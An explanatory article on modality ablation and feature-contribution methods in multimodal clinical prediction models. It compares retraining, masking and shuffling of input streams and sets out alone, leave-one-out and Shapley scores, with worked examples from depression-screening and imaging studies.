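# Modality ablation and feature-contribution analysis in multimodal clinical prediction models: how they are done and how far they can be trusted

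## What modality ablation is and what people conclude from it

A multimodal clinical prediction model uses several kinds of recording to estimate something about a patient, such as whether they are depressed or how severely. Each kind of recording is a modality, such as the sound of the voice, the words spoken, eye movements or the heartbeat. Modality ablation means removing one or more modalities and measuring what changes, usually how much worse the model predicts. Researchers use it to decide which sensors to keep and to explain what a model depends on. Feature-contribution analysis has the same purpose, but it estimates how much each measured quantity, such as average pitch or pause length, contributes to a prediction.

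Papers that propose a new multimodal model usually include a table of ablation results. These tables are easy to produce and look easy to read, but authors draw conclusions of very different strength from similar-looking tables.

### A depression screen with four streams

Suppose a clinic screens for depression with a ten-minute recorded interview. A microphone records the voice, speech-recognition software produces a transcript, an eye tracker follows the gaze, and a sensor records the heart. Software then converts each of these into numbers. It represents the voice by measures of pitch, loudness and pausing, and the transcript by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent meaning. It also counts saccades (quick jumps of the gaze), measures the duration of fixations (the rests between jumps), and calculates heart rate variability, the variation in timing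 from beat to beat. A prediction model uses all these numbers to compute a probability of depression or a predicted score on a questionnaire.

Some published systems are similar to this one. Kumar, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Interpretable Depression Analysis using Visual Physiological Audio and Textual Data*, combined the four types of data named in the title. Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *A virtual reality-based multimodal framework for adolescent depression screening using machine learning*, recorded eye movement, heart activity and EEG (the brain's electrical activity, measured at the scalp) from 51 adolescents with depression and 64 without while they talked to a virtual character.

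Somewhere the model has to combine its streams. Researchers call this step fusion, and it can happen in three places.

In early fusion, the designer joins the features from all streams into one long row and trains a single classifier on it. Wu and colleagues did this with a support vector machine, a standard method that fits a boundary between two groups.

In intermediate fusion, a separate neural network processes each stream, and the model combines the learned representations. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model of this kind in *SIGMA* for the text, audio and video of interviews. It uses cross-attention, which lets the representation of one stream depend on the content of another.

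Late fusion makes a separate prediction from each stream, then combines the predictions. If the voice model gives a probability of 0.6, the transcript model 0.9, the eye model 0.5 and the heart model 0.4, a simple average gives 0.6. *TRI-DEP* (2025), a comparison of speech, text and EEG for detecting depression, found that late fusion consistently beat single streams. Tang and colleagues point out that late fusion cannot represent interactions between streams, such as a hesitant tone changing what a spoken answer means.

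How a researcher removes a modality depends on where the model fuses its inputs. With late fusion, the researcher can drop the heart model and average the predictions of the other three. With early or intermediate fusion, the rest of the model still needs an input where the heart data used to be, so the researcher must either fill the gap or train a new model.

### An ablation table and the sentence drawn from it

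"Ablation" is a surgical term for removal. Nineteenth-century physiologists removed parts of animals' brains to see which abilities disappeared, and neurologists reasoned similarly from patients with brain injuries. Allen Newell brought the term into computing in the 1970s, when he discussed how to find out what each component of a speech-understanding system contributed. Machine-learning researchers now ablate layers, training techniques and inputs.

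*CAF-Mamba* (Zhou, Fiedler and Al-Hamadi, 2026) reports a typical modality ablation of an intermediate-fusion network that detects depression in video blogs. The main dataset holds 1,823 videos gathered from social media, in which 1,475 people, not recruited as clinic patients, talk to a camera. The model takes three streams: the voice, the face (positions of facial landmarks and movements of facial muscles), and the eyes and head (eye landmarks, gaze direction and head pose). Besides the full model, Zhou and colleagues trained versions with only two of the streams. The results are percentages.

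| Stream left out | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.69 | 78.26 | 79.12 | 78.69 |
| Face | 75.96 | 74.23 | 79.12 | 76.60 |
| Eyes, gaze and head | 75.41 | 73.96 | 78.02 | 75.94 |
| Voice | 72.13 | 69.61 | 78.02 | 73.58 |

Readers usually subtract each row of such a table from the top one. Leaving out the voice lowers accuracy by 6.56 points, leaving out the eye stream by 3.28 and leaving out the face by 2.73. Zhou and colleagues point to the drop in precision and conclude that "audio provides more important cues of depression detection" than the other streams.

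The percentages fit a test set of 183 videos, 91 of them from the depressed group. In that set, the full model classified 144 videos correctly, compared with 132 without the voice, 138 without the eye stream and 139 without the face. The twelve-video drop from removing the voice may well reflect a real effect, but the results without the eyes and without the face differ by only one video, which is too little to rank those two streams.

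### The performance measures

The full model flagged 92 videos as depressed, 72 correctly and 20 wrongly. It missed 19 depressed cases and correctly classified 72 of the 92 videos in the other group as not depressed.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the model classifies correctly: 144 of 183, or 78.7%. |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that have the condition: 72 of 92, or 78.3%. |
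| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of cases with the condition that the model flags: 72 of 91, or 79.1%. |
| Specificity | Share of cases without the condition that the model clears: here also 72 of 92, by coincidence. |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R). Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. |
| AUROC | Probability that a random case with the condition gets a higher score than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking 1. |
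| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for flagging moves. Guessing gives roughly the share of cases with the condition, so the baseline is low when the condition is rare. |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the error in a predicted score, in the units of the scale. |
| Concordance correlation | Agreement between predicted and true scores: twice their covariance, divided by the sum of their variances and the squared difference of their means. Perfect agreement gives 1. Scatter lowers it, and so does a constant offset. |
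| Net benefit | True positives minus weighted false positives, per patient. The weight is p / (1 − p), where p is the risk at which a clinician would act. At p = 0.2, four false alarms cancel one case found. |

A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Wu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.921 and an accuracy of 81.7%, but a recall of 0.65. Their model ranked the adolescents well, but at its ordinary cut-off it missed about a third of those with depression.

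Concordance correlation is useful when a model predicts a severity score, because it is close to zero for a model that has learned almost nothing and predicts near the average for everyone. Tang and colleagues' model had a concordance of 0.002 when trained on audio alone. The full model reached 0.762, with a mean absolute error of 3.30 points on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24.

### Folds and seeds

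Because clinical datasets are small, a score depends partly on which patients land in the test set. Cross-validation reduces this dependence. The researcher divides the patients into equal groups, called folds, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until every fold has served as the test set. *MF-GCN* (Rahman, Deb and colleagues, 2025) used ten folds for a model trained on voice, face and eye-tracking data from 103 participants, so each test covered about ten people. All recordings of one person should stay in the same fold, because otherwise the model can score well by recognising the person.

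Results often vary widely under this procedure. In *TRI-DEP*, speech and text together reached an F1 of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The best three-stream configuration, which adds EEG, reached 0.864, a gain of less than half that standard deviation. No pairwise comparison in the study was statistically significant.

Chance in training also affects the results. A neural network starts from random weights and processes its training examples in random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. Changing the seed produces a somewhat different model from the same design and the same patients. Tang and colleagues trained their model with five seeds and got concordances from 0.731 to 0.780. Text alone averaged 0.746, which is within that range, so the apparent benefit of audio and video is hard to distinguish from the effect of the seed.

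*Forecasting Next-Day Alcohol Craving in Individuals With Problematic Alcohol Use* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) went much further and trained each model with 100 seeds. This gives a very precise estimate of the average over training runs, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from which participants happened to be sampled, since all 100 runs use the same 60 people.

### Four claims

Authors use ablation tables to support at least four claims:

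1. Information: the stream carries information about the condition.
2. Reliance: this trained model relies on the stream.
3. Single patient: the stream drove this patient's prediction.
4. Reasoning: the model reasons from the stream as a clinician would.

Each needs more evidence than the one before, and papers often move between them without notice.

The information claim is about the condition and the data, regardless of which model is trained. *MM-SleepNet*, a model that classifies sleep stages from EEG and eye-movement channels, did much better with EEG alone than with eye movement alone, and the paper calls EEG "the main source of information" for the task. A claim of this kind does not require a model. In Wu and colleagues' recordings, depressed adolescents held their fixations for about 0.76 seconds, versus 0.68 seconds in the comparison group, which is some evidence that eye movement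 is informative about depression.

A stream can also be informative but still add little to a particular model. In *Multimodal clinical, sleep, and autonomic correlates across the depressive spectrum*, heart rate variability contributed little to the final models. The paper warns against taking this as evidence that the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat, plays no part in depression, because earlier meta-analyses consistently found lower variability in depressed adults.

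Reliance is a property of one trained model. Tang and colleagues tested it directly by shuffling the audio or the video in their finished model, and almost all predictions stayed the same. In *Multimodal Depression Detection Through Conversational Interactions with an Emotion-Aware Social Robot*, Liao, Su and colleagues (2026) replaced one set of features at a time with random noise during both training and testing, and concluded that linguistic features were "the primary drivers of detection accuracy". That could mean that language is the most informative input, or that their finished system depends on it most.

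Both of these claims concern averages over many people, which may not hold for an individual patient. *Eye Movement Patterns as Robust Biomarkers for Schizophrenia Identification* therefore uses separate analyses for the group and the individual. The group analysis removes an eye-movement feature for all participants, retrains the classifier and records the fall in accuracy. The individual analysis examines one participant at a time, because schizophrenia varies so much between people.

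People tend to make claims about a model's reasoning when the numbers agree with clinical knowledge. Lee and colleagues started with a model that used only daily smartphone surveys and added one baseline measurement at a time. Accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.53 with heart rate variability, 0.52 with EEG and 0.50 with psychological questionnaires. They describe the heart rate variability result as consistent with the known role of autonomic regulation in craving, and suggest that clinicians with few resources might consider heart monitoring first, partly because it is easier to collect than EEG. The difference in accuracy between heart rate variability and EEG was 0.01, and the standard deviations across seeds were 0.02 and 0.03.

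That is still a cautious use of clinical knowledge, as background to a result. *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* (2026) goes further. In one paragraph, it reports that the model "primarily relies on acoustic information" and that long pauses and reduced speech dynamics were among the most influential features, then concludes that the model has learned "meaningful and interpretable cues aligned with domain knowledge" and does not depend on superficial correlations. This conclusion goes beyond reliance on audio to what the pauses represent inside the model, and testing it requires a different kind of experiment from removing the audio.

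## How to remove an input stream: retrain, mask, replace or shuffle

Suppose the clinic wants to know what the voice contributes to its four-stream depression screen. A researcher can train a new model on the other three streams, or keep the trained model and replace its voice input with zeros, random numbers, or another patient's voice. Papers describe all of these methods as removing the audio, but the methods can give very different results for the same patients. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for importance scores, explains that such a score measures importance under one particular intervention and can change when the intervention does.

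### The four procedures

Retraining takes the most work. The researcher deletes the voice features from the training and test data, trains a new model on the rest, and compares it with the original on the same test patients. The difference shows how much worse a model of this design does when trained on only the transcript, eye and heart data. A clinic deciding whether to buy microphones needs this number, because without them it would use a model trained without voice.

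The number is much less informative about how heavily the original model relied on the voice, because the new model adapts. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) also treats this reliance as a separate quantity. The new model can learn from information that the original left unused, either because the original fit poorly or because another input already supplied the same information (*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, 2025). If the transcript contains most of what the voice conveys, the retrained model may perform almost as well as the original, even if the original depended heavily on the voice.

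Masking keeps the trained model and overwrites the test patients' voice features with a constant, usually zero or the average from the training data. These are often the same, since researchers commonly standardise features to a mean of 0. Masking shows what the finished model does when a microphone fails and the software fills the gap with that constant. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies masking to a model that has separate routes for single streams and for combinations of streams. The test disables every route that needs the missing stream and reweights the rest, without retraining. Such a test is only useful if it matches what happens in the clinic, which it doesn't if the real system gives no score without a voice recording.

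Replacement puts varying values in place of the stream. The simplest version draws random numbers with roughly the same mean and spread as the real features. Shuffling instead gives each test patient another test patient's voice, while keeping their own transcript, eye data, heart data and diagnosis. This breaks the link between the stream and the case but preserves the stream's own distribution, as *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) notes. Because every voice is still real, a fall in performance suggests that the model was using something specific to the patient and did not merely need a normal-looking signal at that input.

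All of a patient's voice features should be shuffled together, since shuffling pitch and loudness separately would create combinations that no patient has. The labels should stay in place. *Merit* (2026), on decoding what a listener is attending to from EEG, gaze and the candidate sounds, explains that shuffling the labels breaks every link between inputs and labels. Even a decoder that ignored the brain signals and worked out the answer from the audio would then drop to chance. If only the brain recordings are shuffled, that decoder keeps its accuracy, so the researcher can spot the shortcut.

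*Merit* also shows that shuffling several streams together can hide a change in how much one of them contributes. In its example, EEG alone contributes 0.40. Adding gaze raises the joint contribution to 0.55, but EEG now accounts for only 0.20 of it. Shuffling EEG and gaze together would measure only the joint contribution.

### Two identical streams

Suppose streams A and B are identical copies of a signal s, which has mean 0 and variance 1 and is also the quantity to predict. The trained model computes 0.5A + 0.5B, which always equals s. The measured effect of removing A can then differ widely depending on the removal method.

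A retrained model learns to predict B. Since B equals s, its error is 0.

With A set to zero, the original model predicts 0.5s. It is off by 0.5s, and the average square of that is 0.25.

Shuffling A gives the model an unrelated patient's value, s′, so it predicts 0.5s′ + 0.5s. Its error is 0.5(s − s′), and its mean squared error is 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5.

The table also gives two of the performance measures defined earlier. The AUROC is for identifying patients whose s is above the median, assuming s is normally distributed.

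| Procedure | Prediction | Mean squared error | Concordance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both streams intact | s | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retraining without A | s | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Setting A to zero | 0.5s | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Shuffling A | 0.5s′ + 0.5s | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

None of these results is wrong. B can replace A completely, and yet the trained model takes half of its prediction from A.

Setting A to zero halves every prediction but leaves the patients in the same order. Losing A could do a lot of harm in use, but a researcher who reported only AUROC would conclude that it does none, because AUROC depends only on the order. Suppose the clinic refers everyone with a predicted score above 1. With the intact model, it refers about 16% of patients. With the masked model, it refers only those whose true score is above 2, about 2%.

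Any other model with weight w on A and 1 − w on B would also fit these data perfectly. Masking A then produces an error of w², and shuffling it produces an error of 2w². A model with all its weight on A would have errors of 1 and 2, while a model with no weight on A would have no error under either procedure. Retraining without A gives an error of 0 in every case, because B alone is enough for perfect predictions, however the original model divided the weight.

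The factor of two between shuffling and masking holds more generally for linear models fitted by least squares to standardised inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, proved that shuffling an input with weight β in such a model raises the squared error by 2β² per patient on average. By the same algebra, replacing the input with its mean raises the error by β². Dropping the input and refitting raises it by β²(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the input's variance that the other inputs predict. Masking and retraining therefore give the same score when the streams are unrelated, but retraining gives zero when one stream duplicates another. Scores from different procedures shouldn't be ranked together.

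Networks don't necessarily follow these formulas, but *iStructTab* (2026), a model that classifies skin lesions from an image and a table of patient details, shows the same order. Its accuracy was 85.17% with both streams, 83.37% when the trained model had only the image, and 82.38% when each image was paired with another patient's table.

### Inputs unlike the training data

In the linear example, setting A to zero has a predictable effect. But a neural network trained only on patients with complete data has never received an all-zero voice stream, and nothing in its training determined how it should respond to one. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that, without retraining, it is unclear whether performance fell because information was removed or because the altered input was unlike the training data. It demonstrated this with 16 inputs,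 only four of which carried information, by removing the 12 useless ones first. Performance deteriorated fairly quickly without retraining, whereas with retraining it held up until informative inputs began to be removed.

Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, measured the gap between masking and retraining. They trained models on text and images, then trained text-only versions of the same design, and finally blanked the image in the original models at test time. They did this for 27 combinations of model and dataset, nine of which used chest X-rays with accompanying text. Three of the results, as F1 in percent:

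| Task and type of fusion | Text and image | Retrained on text only | Image blanked at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, joined features | 86.41 | 81.94 | 80.70 |
| Hateful memes, cross-attention | 68.82 | 68.41 | 57.63 |
| Whether an image supports a sentence, cross-attention | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 |

In the last row, masking the images lowered the score by 20 points, but training a model without them lowered it by fewer than five. Masking caused a larger loss than retraining in all 27 combinations, although the difference was below 0.1 point in three of them. Across the nine chest X-ray models, the average loss was 3.1 points with masking and 1.6 with retraining. Masking therefore inflates the estimated contribution of an input in medical data too, but the largest gaps occur in non-medical data.

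A model's response to a blank stream can also depend on the training run. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a study of small language models outside medicine, tested models on questions about images, each with eight possible answers, so guessing would score 12.5%. With the image features set to zero, three separately trained models of the same design scored 42.7%, 43.8% and 18.9%. Shuffling gave much steadier results. All twelve trained models tested scored higher with the correct images than with shuffled ones, by between 2.4 and 5.6 percentage points. A researcher who had trained only the third model and used only zeros would have thought it depended heavily on the images.

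Shuffling avoids blank streams, but it can create combinations of inputs that never occur. In an example from Hooker and Mentch, shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also uses gender would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. They also simulated an outcome that depended on one input, x₁, but not on another, x₂, that was strongly correlated with x₁. Shuffling x₂ made a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predict in regions with almost no training data. Its predictions there were poor, which made x₂ look important.

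This can happen even with a linear model. In an example from *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), the fitted model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, although neither input was related to the outcome. The two inputs were correlated, so their contributions cancelled in real data. Shuffling either input broke the cancellation and reduced performance, which made the input look important. Retraining the model without the input does not have this effect.

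In the depression screen, voice and heart data both vary with age and sex, so shuffling the voice could pair an elderly man's speech with a teenage girl's heartbeat. Conditional resampling reduces this problem by drawing the replacement voice from patients who resemble the original patient on the other streams. It also changes what the test measures. In the example with two identical streams, B determines A, so resampling would leave A unchanged and the score would be 0, as with retraining. Conditional resampling also needs a good estimate of how the streams depend on each other, which is hard to get for a whole stream of speech features with only a few hundred patients.

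### Training with random stream dropout

Masking is easier to interpret if the model was trained with some streams blanked out. In random stream dropout, the training program replaces randomly chosen streams with a placeholder at each step, so the model learns to predict with and without them. *Knockout* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a masked prediction then has a clear meaning if two conditions hold. The choice of what to blank must not depend on the patient's data or diagnosis, and the placeholder must be a value that real data never take, so that it always means "missing". Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the masked output estimates the probability of the outcome given the remaining streams, as a separately trained model would.

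Zero often fails as a placeholder for a missing value. If heart rate variability is on a standardised scale, zero is the average, so the model can't distinguish an average reading from a broken sensor. For single measurements, Nguyen and colleagues recommend −1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or plus or minus 10 on a standardised scale. For images and long lists of features, they recommend zeros or the average, because extreme placeholders can make training unstable with these inputs and a real patient is very unlikely to be average on hundreds of features at once. *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout* (2025) instead learns the placeholder during training.

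The researcher also has to choose how often to blank a stream during training. *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* (2026), a paper on critical-care patients, explains that blanking too rarely gives the model little practice with incomplete cases, while blanking too often leaves it too little real data to learn from.

Dropout training's results with complete data vary. *ECG-R1* (2026), a model that interprets electrocardiograms from both the signal and an image of it, kept most of its performance without the image after dropout training. Dropout improved performance without the image by 24 times as much as it reduced performance with both inputs. In *No Modality Left Behind* (2025), dropout was stable but less accurate than the paper's own method. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) was 0.45 when all training cases were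 complete and 0.44 when only a quarter were, compared with 0.49 and 0.46 for the paper's method. Ordinary training fell to 0.38 when only a quarter were complete.

Nguyen and colleagues got mixed results from dropout training when detecting prostate cancer from three types of MRI image. It raised F1 from 0.432 to 0.639 when only the T2-weighted image was available, but lowered F1 from 0.687 to 0.601 when only the apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC) map was available. They did not compare their method with strong models trained for each pattern of missing inputs, and they warn that it may work less well with limited data. Most clinical datasets are small, so researchers who mask inputs to a dropout-trained model instead of retraining still have to check how closely the results approximate retraining.

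Dropout training also produces a different model, which may rely on its streams differently. In *ShapKO*, Nizam, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same three types of prostate image to compare ordinary training, dropout at a fixed rate, and an adaptive method that more often blanks streams with high Shapley values (a stream's Shapley value is its average added value over all orders of adding the streams). They then masked each stream in the trained models. The results are AUROCs averaged over five folds.

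| Stream masked | Ordinary training | Fixed dropout | Adaptive dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| T2-weighted | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.878 |
| ADC map | 0.777 | 0.824 | 0.855 |
| Diffusion-weighted | 0.747 | 0.765 | 0.775 |

Masking the ADC map lowered the score by 0.054 after ordinary training and by 0.016 after training with fixed dropout. The exact difference is uncertain because scores varied between folds, with standard deviations of up to 0.150 for these results. Still, a researcher explaining a model already in use can't retrain it with dropout, mask the new version and attribute the result to the old one.

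### Retraining and shuffling in the SIGMA study

Tang and colleagues used both retraining and shuffling in their study of depression severity, which together show more than either would alone. They used 275 interviews between a virtual interviewer and adults in the United States, split into 163 for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing. Software removed the interviewer's turns, then computed a text embedding for each participant utterance, along with the average of a set of acoustic measures and the average of measures of facial movement, head pose and gaze.

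Each set of streams below has its own model, trained with five random seeds. The table gives the average results on the 56 test interviews, with the standard deviation across seeds for concordance. The error is in points on the 24-point questionnaire.

| Streams | Concordance | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.746 ± 0.039 | 3.36 |
| Audio | 0.002 ± 0.003 | 5.38 |
| Video | 0.016 ± 0.020 | 5.39 |
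| Text and audio | 0.766 ± 0.019 | 3.31 |
| Text and video | 0.763 ± 0.020 | 3.31 |
| All three | 0.762 ± 0.021 | 3.30 |

Leaving out audio raises the concordance from 0.762 to 0.763, and leaving out video raises it to 0.766. These differences, like the gap between text alone and all three streams, are smaller than the variation between seeds.

These comparisons show that the transcript alone can perform nearly as well as all three streams together. They don't show whether the three-stream model uses the audio, since it could have relied on audio that repeated the transcript, as in the example with two identical streams. The study tested this by shuffling each stream in the finished model. Across the 56 test participants, shuffling the audio changed none of the predicted scores. Shuffling the video changed about 5%, or roughly three people, and shuffling the transcript changed 81 to 82%.

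The count was based on the sum of the most probable answers to the eight questions, so it missed shifts too small to change any answer. It can be done without diagnoses, but it measures how often the output changes, not how much accuracy falls. Some of the changed predictions might be more accurate.

The training procedure partly explains the result. Each multimodal model started with the text component of a trained text-only model, and that component's weights stayed frozen while the audio, video and fusion components trained. The model could therefore use the transcript well from the start, which left little to gain from learning to use the other streams. Its predicted scores correlated at 0.995 with those of the text-only model. A model trained on all streams from scratch might have relied more on the voice.

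But freezing cannot explain why the audio-only model failed, because that model had no text component. The acoustic features are a more likely cause. Averaging pitch and loudness over a whole utterance discards the changes within it. A richer representation of the sound might do better, since Zhou and colleagues, using different recordings, saw their largest drop in performance when they left out the voice. Although the SIGMA results are good evidence about these features in these interviews, they are weak evidence about whether depression can be detected from the sound of a voice.

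Earlier studies of the same interviews had reported moderate success with audio or video alone. Tang and colleagues found a possible reason in how the software handles interviews of different lengths. Without the interviewer's speech, each interview contained between 38 and 190 utterances, and the software padded every sequence with zeros to 203 positions. The network reads the sequence in both directions. Unless the program marks where the interview ends, the backward pass processes all the zeros before it reaches any speech. Its internal state then depends on the number of zeros, so the network can pick up the interview's length.

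Interview length is related to depression severity in these data. A linear predictor that used only the number of utterances reached a concordance of 0.141. The audio-only and video-only models scored 0.002 and 0.016 when trained with the end of each interview marked. When Tang and colleagues retrained them without marking it, both reached about 0.2.

The usual ablation would not have caught this, because an audio-only model with a concordance of 0.2 looks like evidence that the voice reveals depression. Shuffling would not help much either, because moving a whole recording to another patient also moves its length, and any drop in performance would count as an effect of the voice. A length-only baseline, which Tang and colleagues recommend for models that can read the padding, takes little effort and makes the problem obvious.

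### Noise in both training and testing

Liao and colleagues trained their social robot's depression detector on the same collection of interviews, but replaced an input stream with noise in both training and testing. Although this involves replacement, it is a form of retraining, because the new model can learn to ignore the noise. It therefore measures what the other inputs can achieve, but does not show how much the robot's finished model relies on language.

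Hooker and Mentch describe a closely related design, in which the researcher shuffles an input and then trains a new model on the shuffled data. The advantage is that both models have the same number of inputs, so a change in model size doesn't affect the comparison. Liao and colleagues give a similar reason for using noise. But a network trained on few cases may fit some of the noise, which would make the missing stream look more valuable than it was.

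In the robot study, replacing the word-level embeddings reduced the F1 for depression most, followed by replacing the sentence-level embeddings. Replacing the acoustic or facial features caused moderate declines. The word-level and sentence-level embeddings represent the same transcript, and each was replaced while the other remained, so no condition tested the model without language.

Removing voice or face caused moderate declines in Liao and colleagues' study but had negligible effects in the SIGMA study. The cause of this difference is hard to identify because the studies differ in features, fusion and training data as well as removal method. Liao and colleagues also added social-media posts to their training data, with padding in place of the audio and video. Those examples could teach the model only about language, which may have increased its dependence on the transcript. Shuffling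 the voice and face data in the finished model, as in the SIGMA study, would be a quick way to test whether the model uses them.

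## How to score each stream: alone, left out, and across all combinations

After choosing how to remove a stream, a researcher has to decide which combinations of streams to test and how to turn the results into one score per stream. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares 26 explanation methods and finds that each is defined by three choices: how to remove inputs, which aspect of the model's behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the effects. Changing only the summary method can move a stream from second place to last in the ranking.

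### Three scores

Let N be the set of all n streams, and let v(S) be the performance with only the streams in a subset S. We can measure v(S) by training a new model on S or by masking the other streams in the full model. With no streams, v(∅) is 0.5 for AUROC.

| Score of stream i | Formula |
|---|---|
| Alone | v({i}) − v(∅) |
| Leave-one-out | v(N) − v(N without i) |
| Shapley value | Sum, over every set S that lacks i, of w(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)] |

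The weight w(S) is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, where s is the number of streams in S. If the streams are added one at a time, the Shapley value of stream i is the average rise in performance when i is added, taken over all n! possible orders. The weight w(S) is the share of those orders in which exactly the streams in S come before i. When v is based on prediction error, the Shapley value is also a weighted average of leave-one-out scores from the full model and every smaller model that contains the stream, as Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) point out in *Feature Importance*.

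Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. It is the only formula with four properties, which *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) applies to models:

- The scores add up to the total gain, v(N) − v(∅).
- Two streams that add the same amount to every combination get the same score.
- A stream that never changes performance gets zero.
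- If v is the sum of two performance measures, each stream's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

The alone and leave-one-out scores have all of these properties except the first.

Shapley values take more computation. With retraining, four streams require four models for the alone scores, five for leave-one-out, and 15 for Shapley values. With ten folds and five seeds, those 15 models require 750 training runs. Masking takes much less computation because one trained model can be used for every combination. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) used masking to compute exact Shapley values for six streams. But with masking, the researcher has to define v(∅) for a model that always requires an input. The dementia study tried two definitions, the prediction for an entirely average patient and the average prediction over a sample of real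 participants. The two gave different answers for one of its methods.

### Why voice can rank second or last

Suppose the clinic trains a separate model on every combination of text, voice and eye movement, and gets these invented AUROCs:

| Streams | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Text | 0.80 |
| Voice | 0.78 |
| Eye movement | 0.55 |
| Text and voice | 0.81 |
| Text and eye movement | 0.84 |
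| Voice and eye movement | 0.80 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Three streams can arrive in six orders. Each row below shows how much each stream adds when it arrives.

| Order of arrival | Text | Voice | Eye movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, voice, eye | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Text, eye, voice | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Voice, text, eye | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Voice, eye, text | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Eye, text, voice | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
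| Eye, voice, text | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The three scores can now stand side by side:

| Stream | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Voice | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Eye movement | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sum | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Voice ranks second by Shapley value and last by leave-one-out, and neither score is wrong. Voice is a strong predictor, but the transcript supplies nearly all the same information, so adding voice helps a lot if the transcript is not yet in the model and almost not at all if it is.

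The right score depends on the decision. If the clinic already has text and voice and is considering an eye tracker, the eye tracker's leave-one-out score of 0.04 is the gain it would get. If the clinic wants to know whether voice contains information about depression, the alone score is the most direct evidence. The Shapley value reasonably divides credit for the whole 0.35, but it doesn't predict the effect of any particular change. For example, voice has a Shapley value of 0.14, but removing it from the full model lowers performance by only 0.01.

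### Redundancy, synergy and removing pairs

Text and voice carry much of the same useful information, so either can replace the other. Removing one stream at a time hides this redundancy because the other remains, while removing both together reveals it.

| Pair removed | AUROC left | Loss | Sum of the two separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and voice | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Text and eye movement | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
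| Voice and eye movement | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing text and voice together lowers performance by five times the sum of the drops from removing each alone. A reader who saw only the leave-one-out scores might think no stream mattered much.

Synergy is the opposite case, in which streams together provide information that neither provides alone. Suppose an EEG channel records s + e, where s is a sign of disease and e is electrical interference from eye movements, and an eye tracker measures e. The eye tracker cannot predict the disease by itself, so its alone score is zero. But subtracting its signal from the EEG leaves s, so the two together predict perfectly, and the eye tracker's leave-one-out score is positive.

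Researchers often measure both effects with one number, the interaction between streams i and j:

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

The interaction is negative when the pair adds less than the sum of its separate gains and positive when it adds more. For text and voice, it is −0.27 with no other stream present and −0.24 with eye movement present.

The interaction depends on the scale used to measure performance, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean redundancy, nor a positive one synergy. AUROC can't exceed 1, but adding the separate gains of text and voice to 0.50 would give 1.08. If the two streams gave independent, normally distributed scores within each group of patients, with equal spread in both groups, together they would reach about 0.87. The interaction would then be −0.21 without any redundancy. The actual AUROC of 0.81 is below 0.87, which is better evidence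 of redundancy than the negative sign.

By the same calculation, text and eye movement do better together than independent streams would. They reach an AUROC of 0.84, while independent streams with the same separate AUROCs would reach only 0.80. Yet their interaction when voice is absent is −0.01, which on its own would suggest slight redundancy. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) deals with a similar problem by computing interactions on the logarithm of the predicted risk. If it used the risk itself, effects that add up inside the model would multiply, and this would appear in the score as an interaction.

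Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) calculated both Shapley values and interactions in *Lluna*, a system that combines separately pretrained models for different streams. One task was to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia. They kept the trained system fixed and took v to be the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct outcome. Clinical data had a Shapley value of 0.231, PET scans 0.178 and MRI scans 0.094. The interaction between clinical data and PET averaged −0.174, so their contributions overlapped, but it was positive for 22% of the 50 test patients, so the pair wasn't redundant for everyone.

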